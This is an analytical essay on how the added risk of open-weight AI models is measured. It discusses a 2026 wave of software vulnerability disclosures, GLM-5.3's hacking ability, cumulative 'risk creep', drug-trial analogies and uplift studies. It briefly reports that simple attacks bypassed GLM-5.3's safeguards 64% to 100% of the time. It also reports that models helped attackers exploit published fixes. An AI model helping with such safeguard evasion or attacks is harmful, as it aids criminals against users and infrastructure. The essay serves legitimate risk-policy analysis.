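Many serious security flaws became public in the same month, which some commentators called "Black October". The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language most websites use. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity and that developers had to prepare emergency fixes after details leaked. GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, fixed a flaw rated 10. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected versions going back 12 years that customers run on their own servers.

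GLM-5.3's weights had been public for less than two months, so it was easy to connect the two. The known causes of several incidents point elsewhere:

- OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the PHP2Shell flaws before attackers did, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports. OpenAI was presumably referring to a closed model.
- A researcher said that Claude, also closed, had broken the weak cryptographic keys of the Indian company eMudhra in a single request, according to Le Fil IA.
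- LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, went out in a version that contained a password stealer. This was a compromise of the software's distribution, not the discovery of an old flaw.
- Someone accidentally posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat, one of eight incidents listed by Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*

Closed models could also have produced a wave of disclosures without GLM-5.3. Anthropic had been giving Mythos Preview to defenders since April through Project Glasswing, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That many findings would likely lead to a surge of fixes and announcements some months later. Researchers may have used GLM-5.3 to find some of the October flaws, but the timing alone is poor evidence of that.

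Disclosing a flaw is also different from exploiting it. The public may be safer if a defender finds a flaw and users install the fix in time. That protection can fail because a published fix can guide an attacker who has a capable model, as the Firefox experiment shows. An open-weight model could therefore increase the damage from a flaw that a closed model discovered, and counting who found each flaw would not measure that added damage.

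### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert's test case was GLM-5.3, which had crossed the same threshold of hacking ability. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more security incidents after a leak like that of Mythos Preview, but thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a sudden jump in risk. People who had warned that open models would cripple digital infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction, and Lambert thought they were on track to be wrong.

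The disclosures made Lambert less comfortable. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discussed with Florian Brand whether they had been wrong about open models and hacking. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and not being a security expert. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

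Lambert still distinguished between technology companies working harder to protect their users and public infrastructure failing. Lambert thought the Firefox attack showed why finding a flaw is only one stage of causing harm, because the attacker must also get people to visit a malicious page. Lambert also took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, though they could equally mean it was close to its limits.

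It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Z.AI measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, and CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Their versions of the test are roughly comparable, since their scores for GLM-5.2 were within 3 points of each other. But if GLM-5.3, released in August, trailed closed models by the six to seven months that Barry gives, it was at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. If GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, it would be a poor test of what Mythos Preview could have done.

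Even if the two models were equally capable, they became available under different conditions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that the restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. Defenders had been finding flaws for more than four months by the time Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Z.AI had also held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. An open release of Mythos Preview in April would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time. The apparent calm in September is consistent with Lambert's view, but also with the delay having prevented serious harm.

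Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that it also helps defenders. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3. Open models already had weak safeguards, so the ExploitBench scores support the conclusion better than the safeguard tests do. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and 22 points higher than Kimi K3. These scores show a large gain over the open models that attackers already had, which R1's refusal rates did not.

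Joshua Saxe, who had defended Meta's testing of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, was already more worried about GLM-5.2 than about Mythos. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI agent could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. One criminal might supervise a team of agents as they break into several networks, and no provider could see what they were doing.

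Saxe's forecast could come true without a dramatic attack. The first sign would be more break-ins, fraud and extortion of familiar kinds, carried out at lower cost and by less skilled people. Lambert's test is whether open models have crippled infrastructure or caused harms not seen before, so they could pass it even if ordinary cybercrime grew substantially.

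## Whether comparison with earlier models lets risk accumulate

Ordinary cybercrime could grow as Saxe expects even if no single model adds much to it. Developers who compare each new model only with earlier open models might approve every one while the total danger kept rising. The argument for making that comparison is still strong, and the alternatives also have drawbacks.

### The case for comparing with existing open models

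A developer that withholds a model leaves attackers with every open model that others have already published. It can prevent only the attacks that depend on the new model, and only until someone else releases one as good:

attacks prevented = attempts per year × added chance of success × years until an equal model appears

In the earlier invented example, people succeed 9% of the time with the best existing open model and 11% of the time with the new one. If they make 1,000 attempts a year and a rival publishes an equal model after four months, withholding the new model prevents about 7 successful attacks (1,000 × 0.02 × 1/3). If an equal model is already public, withholding the new one prevents none.

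Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would not misuse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits R1's release with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The economic benefits are harder to quantify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, but acknowledge that few studies measure what advanced open-weight models contribute.

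Comparison with existing tools also helps evaluators decide where to spend their effort. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. They would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and allow simpler checks for models well below that level. Relative risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well.

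But an existing open model reduces the benefits of a new release as well as its risks. Researchers who can already download R1 gain little from a second model of the same ability, unless it is cheaper, smaller or easier to adapt. Attackers would value those qualities too. The case for release is strongest when a model improves on its predecessors at harmless tasks but not at dangerous ones. Developers might achieve this in biology by filtering the training data. It is harder in hacking, because attack and defence use much the same skills.

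### How small additions add up

Suppose developers may release any model that raises attackers' chance of success by no more than 3 percentage points over the best open model available. Starting from the 9% model, five developers in turn release models that each add 2 points to the previous model's figure.

| Release | Attackers' chance of success | Added to the previous open model | Added to the original open model (9%) | Added to the web alone (5%) |
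|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 13% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 15% | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 17% | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 19% | 2 | 10 | 14 |

Because the rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps, all five pass, and the chance of success rises by 10 points. At 1,000 attempts a year, that means 100 more successful attacks every year.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a company can always satisfy such a limit by moving at the same pace in smaller increments. In the example, a developer with a 13% model could publish an 11% version first. The post also argues that risk grows faster with more developers, because ten companies that each raise it by 1% in a month raise it by 10% in total. The increases add up this way only if the companies build on one another's releases. If all ten start from the 9% model and publish equivalent 10% models, an attacker's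 best option is still a 10% model, unless combining the models helps.

Small steps are also the hardest to detect. By the same calculation as before, a trial would need about 6,000 people per group to detect the step from 9% to 11%, and nearly 10,000 per group to detect the step from 17% to 19%. Detecting the whole rise from 9% to 19% would take only about 310 per group. Evaluators who always compare a model with its immediate predecessor could run five trials, each larger than any yet attempted in this field, and still miss a change that one moderate-sized trial against the original model would reveal.

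Researchers on several sides of the debate have raised this problem. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it a "boiling frog" scenario, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, calls it "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In the same study that supported the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warned that successive releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without a clear jump at any point. They also expected that, at the current pace, even small open models might one day reach OpenAI's High threshold.

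*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in the newsletter Transformer, makes a sharper version of the complaint. It objects that OpenAI's approach relies on "a moving target" and internal rules, without external oversight. It adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The open-model baseline did shift, even during the study, as newer models came out, but OpenAI also judged gpt-oss against its fixed High threshold. The objection about oversight is stronger, since OpenAI kept its detailed criteria for that threshold private.

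Actual progress has been less even than in the example, and some steps were large, such as GLM-5.3's gain over its predecessor at building attacks. Comparison with earlier models would catch a jump like that if the developer tested for it and was willing to act on the result.

A developer could reply that the 10-point rise would have happened without it, because if only one of the five withholds its model, a rival soon releases a similar one. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post gives an extreme example, in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. The chance of disaster is then 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. If one of the three withdrew, the risk would fall by less than 3 points, but if all three withdrew, it would disappear. The accumulation objection is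 therefore stronger against an industry-wide rule than against any one company's decision to follow it.

### The same problem in drug trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years in non-inferiority trials, which accept a new drug if it is worse than an existing one by no more than an agreed margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how this can lead to biocreep, in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials and effectiveness declines over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates biocreep with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard.

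A stricter margin doesn't solve the problem by itself. Regulators typically aim for a new drug to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If researchers compared each new drug with the latest one, four approvals at that margin could reduce the effect to a sixteenth of the original. The study found that the margins researchers choose do not prevent a decline on average.

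The better remedies return to an older point of comparison. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends testing every new drug against the same high-quality comparator. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine treatments, recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that first compared the existing drug with a placebo. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency has suggested adding a placebo group to the new trial where possible.

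The placebo group also helps researchers interpret a trial that finds no difference between two drugs. The drugs may be equally good, or the trial may have been too poorly run to tell them apart. Researchers can rule out the second explanation if the older drug beats the placebo in the same trial. A web-only group would provide the same check in a trial of two AI models. Doctors often can't justify giving patients a placebo when a proven treatment exists, but a web-only group would raise fewer ethical problems because working without a chatbot doesn't harm participants.

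AI evaluators could use a common comparator too. Open-weight models suit this role because anyone with the files can still run Llama 3.1 405B or R1 exactly as released, while evaluators lose access to a closed model when its developer retires it.

The analogy is limited because a patient usually takes the new drug instead of the old one, while an attacker can use both models. The same problem arises with a principle in European transport regulation, mentioned by Williams and colleagues, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. New trains eventually replace old ones, so the total risk need not grow, but open-weight models remain available after better ones appear. Drug regulators can also refuse to approve the next product in a chain, whereas no authority can block open-weight releases worldwide.

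### Other rules and their costs

The table applies four possible rules to the five invented releases.

| Rule | Releases allowed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 points over the latest open model | All five | Sets no limit on the total |
| At most 10 points over the web without AI | The first three | Counts other developers' additions against a new model |
| No model that gives attackers more than a 16% chance | The first three | Requires an estimate of absolute risk |
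| At most 6 added points a year from all developers together | The first three, if all come in one year | Requires someone to divide and enforce the total |

The simpler of two possible baselines without AI is a fixed date. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used 2023 for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. OpenAI's biological threshold uses 2021. Developers can apply such a standard consistently, but the Forum warns that those who keep to it may fall behind less careful rivals. A fixed date also ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper or DNA suppliers screen orders more strictly, a 2023 baseline gradually stops matching the conditions attackers face.

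The other form is today's world without AI, which Meta now uses to define a "net new" danger. It accounts for cheaper equipment and better defences. Evaluators can approximate it by blocking chatbots, but it becomes more artificial each year as AI-written text spreads across the web. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups both forms as "pre-AI" baselines and finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they use one. It recommends that they make this clear and be ready to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable.

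Developers can reasonably object that both forms seem to attribute harm to companies that did not cause it. In the example, the fifth model gives attackers 14 points more than the web alone, but its developer added only 2 of them. A sixth company that published an equally capable model might add nothing and still have all 14 points counted against it.

Williams and colleagues offer a legal analogy that weakens the objection. A worker develops a fatal cancer after a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible. The analogy is more useful for deciding who should pay after harm occurs than for deciding whether to publish a model. The mine owners have already been negligent, whereas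 the sixth company can still ask whether withholding its model would protect anyone.

A pre-AI baseline also doesn't have to determine the response. If a model gives attackers a 14-point advantage over using the web but none over existing open models, withholding it may do little good. The 14-point advantage would still be a reason to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend in Transformer. A company that compared the model only with existing open models would find no added risk and have no reason to warn anyone.

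An absolute ceiling is the most direct way to limit how much risk accumulates. A limit on uplift over a fixed baseline is also a ceiling, since 10 points over 5% is 15%. To set a ceiling, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate absolute risk well enough to know when a model exceeds that level. A ceiling alone would still let a developer go from 9% to 15% in one release, which the 3-point rule would prevent, so using both rules works better than using either alone.

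Voluntary ceilings are fragile. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Once somebody publishes a 19% model, companies that keep to the 16% ceiling forgo the benefits of releasing their own models and prevent little harm. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the meantime, a careless developer can raise the baseline for everyone who compares new models with existing ones, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

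The LessWrong post also mentions a maximum rate at which a developer may add risk, an option that nobody seems to have proposed. If this applied to the whole industry, developers would share one annual limit. With a limit of 6 points, the first three releases in the example would reach it, and the fourth developer would have to wait until the next year. Risk would still accumulate, but more slowly, which could be enough if defences improve at the same rate. But developers would have an incentive to release early, before others reached the limit, and an authority would need power over companies in the United States, China and Europe. It would also have to measure additions of 1 or 2 points, which requires trials with thousands of people.

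### When an earlier model is a true substitute

Any comparison with existing models assumes that attackers could use those models instead. Williams and colleagues examine this assumption for companies that want to weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. They argue that total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

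Whether attackers know the model exists is probably the least serious problem for Llama 3.1 405B and R1, which were front-page news. But attackers may not know which of the many models published since is best for a particular harmful task, and a famous company's release could attract people who would never have found an obscure equivalent.

Hardware requirements can matter much more. Suppose a developer publishes a model no more capable than the 9% model in the example, but small enough to run on a laptop. It would add nothing on a benchmark, but it would raise the chance of success from 5% to 9% for someone who could not run the older model and had only the web. R1-0528 and the much smaller gpt-oss-120b differ in the hardware they need. People can narrow this difference by renting access to large open models, but the hosting company may then be able to see what they are doing.

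The comparison also depends on the user's skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their lack of expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to make better use of the same information. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already so capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more. An older model that needs careful prompting and correction may therefore be a good substitute for a newer one when an expert team uses it, but not when a beginner does. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

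Finally, two models may be more useful together than either is alone. The calculations above assume that an attacker simply uses the best one. Where models have complementary strengths, the correct comparison is:

added uplift = P(success with the web, old models and new model) − P(success with the web and old models)

A new model that scores no higher than its predecessors could still add to the risk. Attackers can also improve a model after its release. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison at release therefore cannot determine how much harm the model will eventually cause.

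### What control groups have used since 2025

Evaluators can compare a model's benchmark scores with those of any other model, but uplift depends on what people achieve with the model's help. In human trials from 2025 and 2026, most control groups could use the web but not AI.

| Trial | Control group | Group with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Internet only | Internet and OpenAI's o1 | Too small for a statistical conclusion |
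| Hong and colleagues | Internet, with language models blocked | Internet and leading closed models | 6.6% of controls and 5.2% of the AI group completed the main tasks |
| Zhang | Internet only | Language models | AI group 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | Traditional search engine | A model under test before release | Material uplift in radiological scenarios only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Kimi K3 | Beam | No significant difference |

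*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

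Only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a rise of more than 160%. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the controls, and a later combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

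Hong and colleagues blocked models from other companies, so neither group used R1 or Llama. Their trial measures how much the best closed models of mid-2025 helped compared with using the web alone. It can't show how much of that benefit an open model could already have provided, or whether a newer open model would add more.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models also outperformed experts with internet access on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. These findings and those from Hong's trial could both be right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, and good written answers may not help someone keep cells alive.

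*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Participants with limited scientific training wrote plans for fictitious attacks, and experts graded them without knowing who had used the model. The researchers defined uplift as the improvement over public research and tools, but gave the control group only a search engine. Open models are also public tools. If the control group had used one, the uplift in the radiological scenarios might have been too small to count as material.

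One group in the same study wrote plans without the model, then revised them with it on a second day. The control group didn't return for a second day, so any improvement in the revised plans combines the effects of the model's help and the extra time. Meta's hacking trial had the same weakness.

The trial of Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, is the exception. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares ten people who used Beam with ten who used Kimi K3, and uses the result to judge marginal risk. This is the right kind of comparison for deciding what Beam adds to existing open models. But with groups this small, by a standard calculation, the average Beam user would have had to outperform about 90% of the Kimi K3 users for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A comparison between two AI models also can't show how far both have raised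 people's abilities above what they could do with the web alone.

If control participants secretly use AI, a trial can also miss uplift. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. In Hong's trial, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

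A trial with three groups would avoid having to choose one baseline. One group would use only the web, another the web and an older open model such as R1, and the third the web and the new model. In the example, detecting the 2-point difference between the older and new models would still take thousands of participants, but the gap between the web-only group and the new-model group would be much easier to measure. If successive developers gave comparable participants the same tasks and always included a web-only group, they could see the total gap grow from 6 points to 14 without detecting any single increase.
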